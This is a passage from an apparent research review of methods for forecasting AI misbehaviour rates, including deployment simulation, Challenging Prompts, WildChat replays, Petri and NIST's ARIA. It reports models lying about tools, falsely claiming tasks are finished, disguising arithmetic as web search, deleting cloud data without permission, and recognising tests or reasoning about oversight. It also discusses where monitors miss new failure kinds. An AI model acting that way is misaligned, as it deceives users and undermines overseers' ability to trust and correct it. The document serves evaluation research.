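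Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating catastrophic harm from customers' use as less likely than catastrophic harm from internal use, at least for kinds of misalignment that the company already knows about or that appear only in particular situations. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model's processing is influenced by aims that a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable. Other laboratories have also accepted outside scrutiny of internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

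Choosing the right population removes one source of coverage error, but others can remain. Monitoring may miss some internal sessions, and staff tasks may change, particularly if employees give a more capable model longer assignments with less supervision.

Very low rates are also less reassuring in this setting. If a laboratory's agents produce 100 million completions in a month, a behaviour found in 0.001% of them would occur 1,000 times. That total hardly matters if each case is harmless, such as a mistyped web address, but the average rate is a poor measure of the danger if even one of those cases could corrupt an important safety experiment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doubts much of Anthropic's reasoning about these risks but considers pilot use inside the laboratory valuable evidence if the company monitors it properly.

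METR examined the August argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought it most likely that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

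This criticism applies even though staff are the correct population. A low rate of observed incidents is evidence of low risk only if serious incidents would have appeared in the count. If current models are safe mostly because they cannot do great harm, their record is also weak evidence about more capable successors, even when the same employees use them for the same work.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR therefore assessed the company's reasoning but did not count again the incidents or completions behind its rates. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

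## Selected prompts compared with failure rates in real traffic

To check whether a test score predicts what users will experience, a laboratory has to grade the released model's real conversations in the same way. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for successive models in the GPT-5 series. For nine kinds of forbidden content, they could compare the failure rate on Challenging Prompts and the rate forecast by deployment simulation with the rate in ChatGPT traffic after release. The rates on the selected prompts predicted poorly how common each failure would be. The simulation was much more accurate, although its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21.

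### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates while the public is still using GPT-5.2. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, remove identifying details, and delete everything after each sampled message. The earlier messages stay, including GPT-5.2's replies.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next response in a setting as close to the real ChatGPT as possible.
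3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misaligned behaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any important ones to the list.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every category on the list and calculate the share of responses that fail. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to a random sample of real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the rates.

Because GPT-5.4 writes only one response per conversation, the forecast does not account for how users would react to that response. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary tests. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last response in each conversation. When grading for misaligned behaviour, it also read the tested model's reasoning.

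The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or responses that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. OpenAI has Challenging Prompts for nine of the eleven content categories and for none of the others.

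### The registered forecasts and their revisions

Williams and colleagues preregistered their GPT-5.4 forecasts, filing their predictions and statistical tests before looking at the results. They first filed these on 6 March 2026, which they describe as before the model's release, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March. The discrepancy hardly matters, because nobody on the team looked at the production results until 21 April.

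More importantly, the team made the simulation more realistic after the release and filed new forecasts on 20 April. The team still made these without seeing the results, but anyone deciding in March whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the older forecasts. The new forecasts weren't better in every category. In its system card, OpenAI had forecast about 47 harassment violations per 100,000 responses. The April forecast was 36.5 and the measured rate was 63.4, so the update made this forecast less accurate, assuming the grader stayed the same.

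After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in what they had registered. The code that turned Challenging Prompts scores into forecasts contained an error, and they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting each mistake made deployment simulation look worse relative to the other methods.

### No single factor converts one rate into the other

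The results for GPT-5.4 show how loosely its scores on Challenging Prompts relate to its failures among users.

| Category | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in production | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 to 1 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 to 1 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 to 1 |
| Help with violent crime | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 to 1 |
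| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 to 1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 to 1 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | None |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | None |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 to 1 |

In the selected set, GPT-5.4 failed on graphic violence two and a half times as often as on sexual content, but in real traffic it produced forbidden sexual content eight times as often as forbidden violence. Estimating the real violence rate from the selected set, using the ratio between real and selected failure rates for sexual content, would give about 280 failures per 100,000 responses, twenty times the actual figure.

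The ratios differ partly because the scores don't measure how often users make risky requests. If every real failure came from a request as difficult as those in the set, such requests would make up about 1.6% of user messages for sexual content and 0.08% for violence.

That reading does not hold for extremism, where a model that never failed on the selected prompts failed 4.6 times per 100,000 responses in production. The set may lack the kinds of request that cause these failures, or it may be too small. If it has at most 88 extremism prompts, as GPT-5.5 Instant's scores implied for a later version of the set, then by the rule of three, a model with no failures on them could still fail on up to 3.4% of such prompts.

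Ranking the nine categories by score gives a fairly similar order to ranking them by production rate, with a rank correlation of about 0.78. The scores could therefore help a laboratory guess which failures are more common, but not how common they are.

A separate conversion factor for each category would not solve the problem, because the factors change from model to model. For hate, the ratio was about 1,000 to 1 for GPT-5, 420 to 1 for GPT-5.1, 120 to 1 for GPT-5.2 and 150 to 1 for GPT-5.4. Applying GPT-5's ratio to GPT-5.4's score would give 5.6 failures per 100,000 responses, but the measured rate was 39.

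An old model's score can change when OpenAI retests it. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 gave safe responses to 83.7% of Challenging Prompts about non-violent crime. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported 99.0% for the same model, so its measured failure rate had dropped from 16.3% to 1.0%. A factor for converting the March failure rate into a rate in real traffic would not have worked for the April one.

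Small groups of similar prompts can also distort a score. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% for hate, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text containing forbidden content. Its policy allows such translations. A random sample of traffic would include these requests only as often as users make them.

### What the results imply about prompts written by staff

Every Challenging Prompt began as a real user's message, so the study doesn't measure how prompts written by internal testers compare with production traffic. Its results apply to such prompts only by analogy, and the analogy is stronger for failure rates than for comparisons between models.

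Like Challenging Prompts, a staff-written set doesn't show how often users raise each subject, which limits its use for estimating failure rates. Writing better prompts wouldn't fix this. Staff-written prompts may also differ from users' messages in wording, language and the amount of preceding conversation, whereas Challenging Prompts share these features with at least some real traffic. Williams and colleagues therefore regard Challenging Prompts as a strong example of traditional testing, and the failure rate in production would probably be harder to estimate from a staff-written set.

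Staff-written prompts could still be better for comparing models. An employee who writes a prompt from the company's policy, without checking which models fail on it, avoids the bias towards newer models that comes from selecting prompts that older models failed. To find out whether this advantage outweighs the less realistic wording, a laboratory would have to run both kinds of set on several models and compare the results with failure rates in production.

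### Predicting whether a failure will become more common

For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a failure will become more or less common. The nine categories and three model changes (GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.1 to 5.2 and 5.2 to 5.4) give 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

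Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where every model had a perfect score. The researchers counted these ties as wrong, which is reasonable because a tie gives no warning, but the selected prompts predicted the wrong direction of change only three times. The simulation was also wrong in one of those three cases. Both methods predicted less forbidden sexual content from GPT-5.2 than from GPT-5.1, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 responses.

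The two methods therefore disagreed in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. If the methods were equally good, a split this uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because the cases are not independent. The same category appears up to three times, and consecutive comparisons share a model's rate. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

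### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI reports that the simulation's forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the 20 categories and three releases. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Forecasts and production rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation reflects large, lasting differences between categories, such as the gap between fabricated facts and extremism. A laboratory could have predicted those differences from the previous model's record.

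The first registered hypothesis was therefore a more demanding test: that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The second was that the simulation would be more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts. To produce those estimates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category to the logarithms of three earlier models' scores and production rates, then used the line to convert GPT-5.4's score into a forecast.

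They scored every forecast with the same formula. If a forecast gives a failure rate of *p*, and graders later find *K* failures in *N* responses, then

loss = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The loss is smallest when *p* equals the observed rate *K*/*N*. The researchers averaged the difference in loss between the two methods over all categories, then calculated how often an average at least as favourable to the simulation would arise if the sign of each difference were random.

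| Version of the forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Better in 11 of 20 categories, *p* = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after changes to the simulation | Better in 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| After correction of the two errors | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

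The evidence doesn't support any version of the first hypothesis. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which made a forecast of "no change" hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. A forecast of no change does well on average, but it can't warn of a new problem, so it is of limited use to a laboratory that wants a warning.

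The average also depends heavily on a few common failures, because the formula gives them more weight. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts 322 times per 100,000 responses. The simulation had forecast 127, which was much further off than GPT-5.2's rate of 268. For lying about tools, the simulation's forecast of 198 was close to the measured rate of 207, while GPT-5.2's rate had been only 65. These two results almost cancel out. Without fabricated facts, the category affected by the copying error, the simulation would have had the better average.

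The evidence for the second hypothesis is better but still weak. Nine categories give 512 possible combinations of signs, and 24 of them favour the simulation at least as much as the real results do, so *p* = 24/512, or 0.047. Williams and colleagues don't call this confirmatory, because they corrected the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the production rates. The correction hurt their own method, so there is little reason to suspect they chose it to get a good result. But with the forecasts from March, the only ones that existed around the release, the result was not significant at the usual 5% level.

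Most of the simulation's advantage comes from three categories. For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4's perfect score led to a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses, but the measured rate was 11.4. For extremism, the forecast was 0.1 and the measured rate was 4.6. For sexual content, the forecast was 53.9 and the measured rate was 110.2. The selected prompts gave better forecasts for harassment, self-harm and graphic violence.

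### Calculator hacking

The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a behavior first seen in GPT-5.1 in which the model disguises arithmetic as web search. GPT-5.2 did this 11.0 times per 100,000 responses, and the simulation forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. It rose instead to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

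The simulation was better at finding unknown failures than at forecasting how often known ones would occur. The researchers retrospectively simulated GPT-5.1's release and found that their automated search would have caught calculator hacking before any user encountered it. Nobody had to think of writing an arithmetic question, because users had already asked many.

This is only one success, with a behaviour that was relatively common. The third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of responses. At that rate, a behaviour would occur about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times would be about 0.5%. The researchers assumed that their search would catch anything that occurred at least ten times, and it found nothing new in GPT-5.4's production traffic. The result is consistent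 with the hypothesis, but calculator hacking is the only evidence that the search works that well. (Rarer failures need other methods.)

### Whether the errors came from the prompts or the environment

A forecast can fail because users' conversations have changed since the laboratory collected them, or because the simulated environment doesn't match the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on prompts from its own release. Let *A* be the simulated failure rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, *B* the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations, and *C* the rate in production. Then

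*A*/*C* = (*A*/*B*) × (*B*/*C*)

The ratio *A*/*B* shows the effect of using older conversations, since the model and the simulated environment are the same in both runs. The ratio *B*/*C* shows the effect of the environment. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, the two effects partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The main cause of the environment errors was probably that the researchers generated responses with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. OpenAI also suspects that removing identifying details makes graders see fabricated facts where there are none.

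In survey terms, *A*/*B* reflects a coverage problem, because last season's users are used to represent next season's, while *B*/*C* is closer to measurement error. A factor of 2.5 is much smaller than the twentyfold differences between conversion factors for Challenging Prompts. An old random sample of users' conversations can therefore be a much better guide than a current set of selected ones. This holds for successive versions of one chatbot released months apart, but may not hold after a sudden change in a model's abilities or tools.

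The failure rate depends on when conversations are sampled, even if the model stays the same. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the reverse was true for the categories with the largest changes. OpenAI was also updating system prompts during these periods, so users' behaviour doesn't explain all of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

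### Whether models can recognise the test

Realistic prompts also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also used a monitor to search the model's reasoning for "metagaming", or thoughts about how someone might grade or oversee it.

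| Source of the prompts | Identified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, public software repair tasks | 100% | 29% |
| MonorepoBench, OpenAI's private coding tasks | 99.5% | 17% |
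| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, private questions | 98.9% | 0.8% |

Models mistook real traffic for a test 5% of the time, about as often as they recognised the simulation as one. Unexpected tool errors are one reason models suspect a test. According to a reply under Williams and colleagues' forum post, this may be why such suspicions were slightly rarer in simulated conversations than in real ones.

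Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. The copy of GPT-5.2 identified almost every AIME problem as a test, but the model solving the problems rarely reasoned about oversight. The concern is greater for scheming and reward-hacking tests, where graders judged that reasoning about oversight often influenced what the model did.

These figures may not apply to every set that staff write. The tests in the table are mostly elaborate scenarios, coding tasks and exam questions, and the detector often relied on obvious features of the format, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. None is a set of short harmful requests like Anthropic's. Such requests might be easy to recognise for other reasons, perhaps because they are unusually blunt, but Williams and colleagues did not measure this.

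### Traffic that the study left out

The study has coverage gaps of its own, since its filters remove employees, business customers, users who refuse to share their data and conversations with attachments, among others. It also covers only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason at length before they answer.

These gaps could matter more than the forecasting errors. Suppose the traffic in the study made up 60% of all responses, and the model produced harassment three times as often in the other 40%. The overall rate would then be about 114 per 100,000, or 1.8 times the measured rate of 63.4. That discrepancy is larger than the simulation's median error, and the comparison with production would not reveal it, because both sets of data passed through the same filters. Williams and colleagues don't report what share of all traffic they studied.

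Failure rates probably do differ for some of the missing groups. Companies that build OpenAI's models into their products write their own system prompts, and Anthropic's results on claude.ai showed that changing a system prompt can alter a failure rate more than tenfold. People who upload a contract or a medical report ask the model to work from that document, which allows errors that a typed question does not.

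Excluding employees from the chat data also prevents the most useful comparison for judging internal testing, which is between staff and public failure rates within one product. OpenAI could have reported this difference if it had graded employees' ChatGPT conversations in the same way. The coding data don't allow the comparison either, because they come only from employees.

### Replaying employees' coding sessions

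For coding agents, Williams and colleagues simulated an internal release. They had GPT-5.5 carry out the final turn of about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. A session can involve hundreds of actions that read or change files, databases and websites. Recreating all these systems exactly is often impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on the live ones could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

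The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a searchable collection of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. To test the simulation, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

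A judge that compares pairs of sessions will rarely encounter a failure that occurs once in 10,000, so this test could miss unrealistic rates of rare behaviour. A second check partly addresses this. When the researchers replayed the sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, misaligned behaviour occurred at rates similar to those in employees' real sessions, and OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the margins of error.

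The replay forecast slightly more misalignment for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. Both models took actions at the second-highest severity level in 0.01% of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines that level as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next family, would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use. OpenAI reports that a September replay of more than 54,000 internal tasks produced about half as many flags for more serious misalignment with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

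This is good evidence that past staff sessions can predict future staff sessions, but not that they can predict customers' sessions. The original sample also included only staff sessions for which OpenAI had a complete record of the code, so it may under-represent staff work that is hard to reconstruct.

The counts also depend on the monitor that flags misbehaviour. OpenAI tested it on 21 real sessions that staff had placed at the second-highest severity level, and it flagged them correctly 97.6% of the time. The company then simulated an unfamiliar kind of failure by removing the relevant category's description from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still placed 95% of such cases at the third-highest level or above, but it rated fewer than half of them as severe. Human reviewers mainly read sessions in the top two levels at the time, so they could have overlooked many failures of a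 new kind.

### Later forecasts and outside views

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but changes to its method make them hard to compare over time. It forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that drop probably comes from the change in how OpenAI measures the rate, because it found no significant difference in harassment when it ran both models through the updated simulation. The updates were so extensive that OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release.

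The paper compared a simulation of GPT-5.5 with real GPT-5.5 traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. The prompts came from GPT-5.5's own users, so the comparison tests the simulated environment but not whether older conversations can predict newer ones. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking, which is encouraging, but the earlier simulation had also forecast very little of it for GPT-5.4.

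To reduce the effect of such errors, OpenAI now compares the simulated new model with the simulated old one, so that any distortion common to both cancels out. It reported four changes as significant, including a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. But it used a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for testing about 20 categories at once. Chance alone would produce around two significant results in that many tests.

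In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi welcomes the move from difficult prompts to production traffic, arguing that for most forbidden content the typical failure rate matters more than whether a determined user can get a bad answer. thezvi also complains that changes in method make many results impossible to compare with those in earlier cards.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the main comparison because both the prompts and the production rates come from OpenAI's private logs. Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, though they needed OpenAI's production data to measure the accuracy of those forecasts.

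## Public chat logs and recruited testers as substitutes

Outside evaluators cannot sample a laboratory's production traffic, but they can use conversations that people have agreed to make public, or recruit members of the public to test a model. Public logs have given rough but useful forecasts of failure rates in ordinary chat, but much worse forecasts for behaviours that involve tools. Recruited testers may find failures that staff would not think to look for, though how many they find depends on whom the organisers recruit and what tasks they set.

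### Who is in WildChat

WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024 (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). Its creators offered free access to anyone who agreed to let them collect the transcripts anonymously. The service ran on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations of AI software, and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

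The offer appealed most to people who already knew the site. Zhao and colleagues expected most users to have links to the IT community and thought anonymity might attract people looking for toxic content. People who did not want strangers to read their conversations had good reason to stay away, although the logs include job applications and explicit sexual content. The logs contain little of companies' internal use and nothing from people who started using chatbots after the collection ended.

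*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat-4.8M, an expanded version of WildChat, with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Even people who used WildChat on ten days or fewer had unusual interests.

| Share of conversations, users active on 1 to 10 days | Bing Copilot | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
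| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Copilot is an imperfect benchmark, since the sample covers only its English-language interface and many people used it to look things up. But the differences are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) that WildChat covers "the full range of how people actually use AI". That study also narrowed the frame to the 478,498 English transcripts out of 1,039,785, removed conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. Any failure rate from this sample therefore excludes most jailbreak attempts and all conversations in other languages.

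An evaluator could weight WildChat to match a different mix of subjects. Matching Copilot's occasional users would mean counting each travel conversation about 5.3 times and each creative one about 0.16 times. If travel made up 0.6% of a sample of 100,000 conversations, the sample would include only 600 travel conversations, and finding no failures in them would give an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate for travel conversations.

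Weighting by subject does not make a chat log that closed in 2024 represent the people who have joined since. Over six months, simple factual queries fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot users' requests, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users barely changed their habits, and that newcomers with different habits caused most of the shift.

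Collecting for longer can bring in automated traffic. WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025, but its later months contain huge numbers of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation. These look more like software calling a free service than people chatting, so Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything from September 2024 onwards.

The choice of public log also matters. *WildVis* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. WildChat had a cluster of requests for Midjourney image-generation prompts, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had a cluster about chemistry. A test of dangerous chemistry advice could therefore give different results on the two logs, even with the same model and grader. Running the test on both would at least show how much the result depends on the log.

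### Replaying old conversations with new models

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) checked WildChat against OpenAI's own production traffic. They took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final response to each. They then graded the responses for 19 kinds of failure and compared the rates with those in production.

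The rates forecast from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with the production rates, compared with 0.91 when Williams and colleagues used recent production conversations. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that range is about 0.9 to 110. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, because the rates span four orders of magnitude, but it can easily miss a doubling between one model and the next. Part of the error is due to chance. If a failure occurs 4 times per 100,000 responses, a sample of about 100,000 could easily contain two or six cases.

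WildChat was also informative about differences between models. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models within each category, the WildChat and production rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 disguised arithmetic as web search (calculator hacking) about as often as it did in production. The conversations predate GPT-5.1 by at least 18 months, but people were already asking chatbots to do arithmetic.

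Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents: calculator hacking, fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, lies about tools, false claims to have finished a task, and promises to work in the background. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that figure. If the forecasts in all six categories had been wrong by a factor of 37 or more, nearly a third of all forecasts would have been off by more than a factor of 11, but only about 5% were.

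The likely cause is that WildChat contains few conversations in which a model uses tools or works through a long task. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The production rates came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex, so WildChat's error for a real coding agent is unknown and could be larger.

### Why the post and the paper give different errors

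Sheahan and Carroll published their post alongside the main paper on deployment simulation, which they wrote with Williams and colleagues. The paper also tests WildChat, with somewhat better results.

| | Post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |
| Categories | 19 | 20 |
| Average error for misaligned behaviour | Factor of 3.6 | Factor of 2.5 |
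| The same, if the grader cannot see the model's reasoning | Factor of 4.0 | Factor of 3.1 |

Across all categories, the paper reports an average error of a factor of 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for recent production data. WildChat's errors were thus about 1.4 times as large, compared with 1.86 times in the post. The post attributes such differences to its two additional models. The categories also differ slightly, since the post includes biological risk but omits sexual content involving minors and awareness of being tested. The post also appears to use a stricter comparison, basing simulations on each model's own traffic rather than its predecessor's.

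Williams and colleagues report that WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is more informative for a release decision.

Outsiders usually cannot see the model's reasoning, so the results obtained without access to it matter most to them. In the paper, the average loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. In the post, however, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader who sees only a confident answer cannot tell whether the model had doubts.

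These error figures don't account for how outsiders usually test models. Sheahan and Carroll ran the WildChat conversations through the same safety systems as ChatGPT, but an independent evaluator would normally send them through the API to the model without those systems, where failure rates can be very different. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, because its users were talking to ChatGPT.

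### Agreement with an artificial audit

To compare laboratories, Sheahan and Carroll then sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. Published Petri scores were also available for 11 of the models. Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for auditing models, generates long artificial conversations designed to bring out deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misbehaviour.

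The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. If there were no ties, one model was two places out of order and two others were one place out. The rankings agreed this closely even though one was based on ordinary, mostly brief chats and the other on scenarios that hardly any user would create.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. WildChat may pick up a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, even though its scenarios target rarer and more serious ones. They don't know which is right. If the second is, a model could rank well on both tests and still have a rare, dangerous tendency that neither measures.

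Release dates could also explain much of the agreement. Both methods show models improving over time, so any two reasonable measures of quality would tend to rank newer models above older ones. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would test this, though 11 models are too few to divide up. Separate rankings for Petri's most serious behaviours would help distinguish between the two original explanations.

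Another concern is that a judge model from OpenAI may favour responses shaped by OpenAI's policies. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one particular judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the same bias.

### NIST's comparison of three kinds of testing

In autumn 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) piloted ARIA, a programme that tested the same applications in three ways. The models are old, but the design is still useful because it holds the application constant while changing who tests it. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

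NIST first sent each application a fixed list of prompts. Red-teamers then tried to make it break its rules, for example by getting the meal planner to include an ingredient that the user could not eat. Finally, field testers used it as an ordinary person might, on assigned tasks such as planning a meal around their own dietary needs. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes this last stage as a way to study how people engage with AI in regular use. NIST hoped to learn how often an application helps or harms people, and which people it helps or harms.

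NIST (2025), the full report on the pilot, gives the results for three of the applications. The scores, which are not failure rates, run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean a greater risk that the application does not do its job properly.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teamers | Field testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
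| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

A different kind of testing gave the worst score for each application. Someone who saw only the fixed prompts would think the travel planner almost faultless and the meal planner poor, while field testing made the two look similar. (NIST advises against comparing applications with one another, because each had a different task.)

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) used small samples. Its scores for the three applications came from 196 annotated sessions, with opinions from 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. That is an average of about 22 sessions for each combination of application and testing method, and the scores have no margins of error. Even if the 19 field testers had been a random sample of users and none had met a particular problem, that problem could still affect about 15% of users.

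The meal planner scored poorly on a short, narrow list of fixed prompts. Seven of the eight asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy or a $50 budget. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: users missed problems that expert annotators noticed, the application handled isolated automated prompts badly, or the prompts did not resemble real meal planning. The first cannot be the whole explanation, because annotators also graded the field testers' sessions and gave them 3.56, far below the 6.30 for the fixed prompts.

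Red-teamers caused more rule-breaking than field testers. On the annotators' measure of whether an application broke its rules, red-teamers' sessions scored 3.87 against field testers' 3.42 for travel, 5.40 against 3.26 for television and 4.24 against 2.50 for meals. A laboratory that used the red-teamers' sessions to estimate everyday risk would have overstated it for every application, by a different proportion each time.

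### How the choice of graders affects the result

Field testers and annotators sometimes disagreed about the same kind of failure. Field testers' answers about whether the television guide had revealed spoilers translated into a score of 0, while annotators gave its field sessions 3.26 for breaking the rules. Part of the gap arises because annotators also counted cases where the application withheld information it should have given. Testers may also miss a spoiler if they have not seen the series.

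Differences among trained graders can be large too. Across ARIA's annotated dialogues, NIST counted 185 judgments that an application had broken a rule, 445 that it had not and 111 in which the annotator could not tell. The share of violations among these judgments is 25% if none of the uncertain cases broke a rule and 40% if all of them did. In a separate set that NIST lists as calibrated, the share was 18%, although the two sets may contain different dialogues. When Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether a chatbot had completed the user's task, the two judges agreed on only 62% of the conversations.

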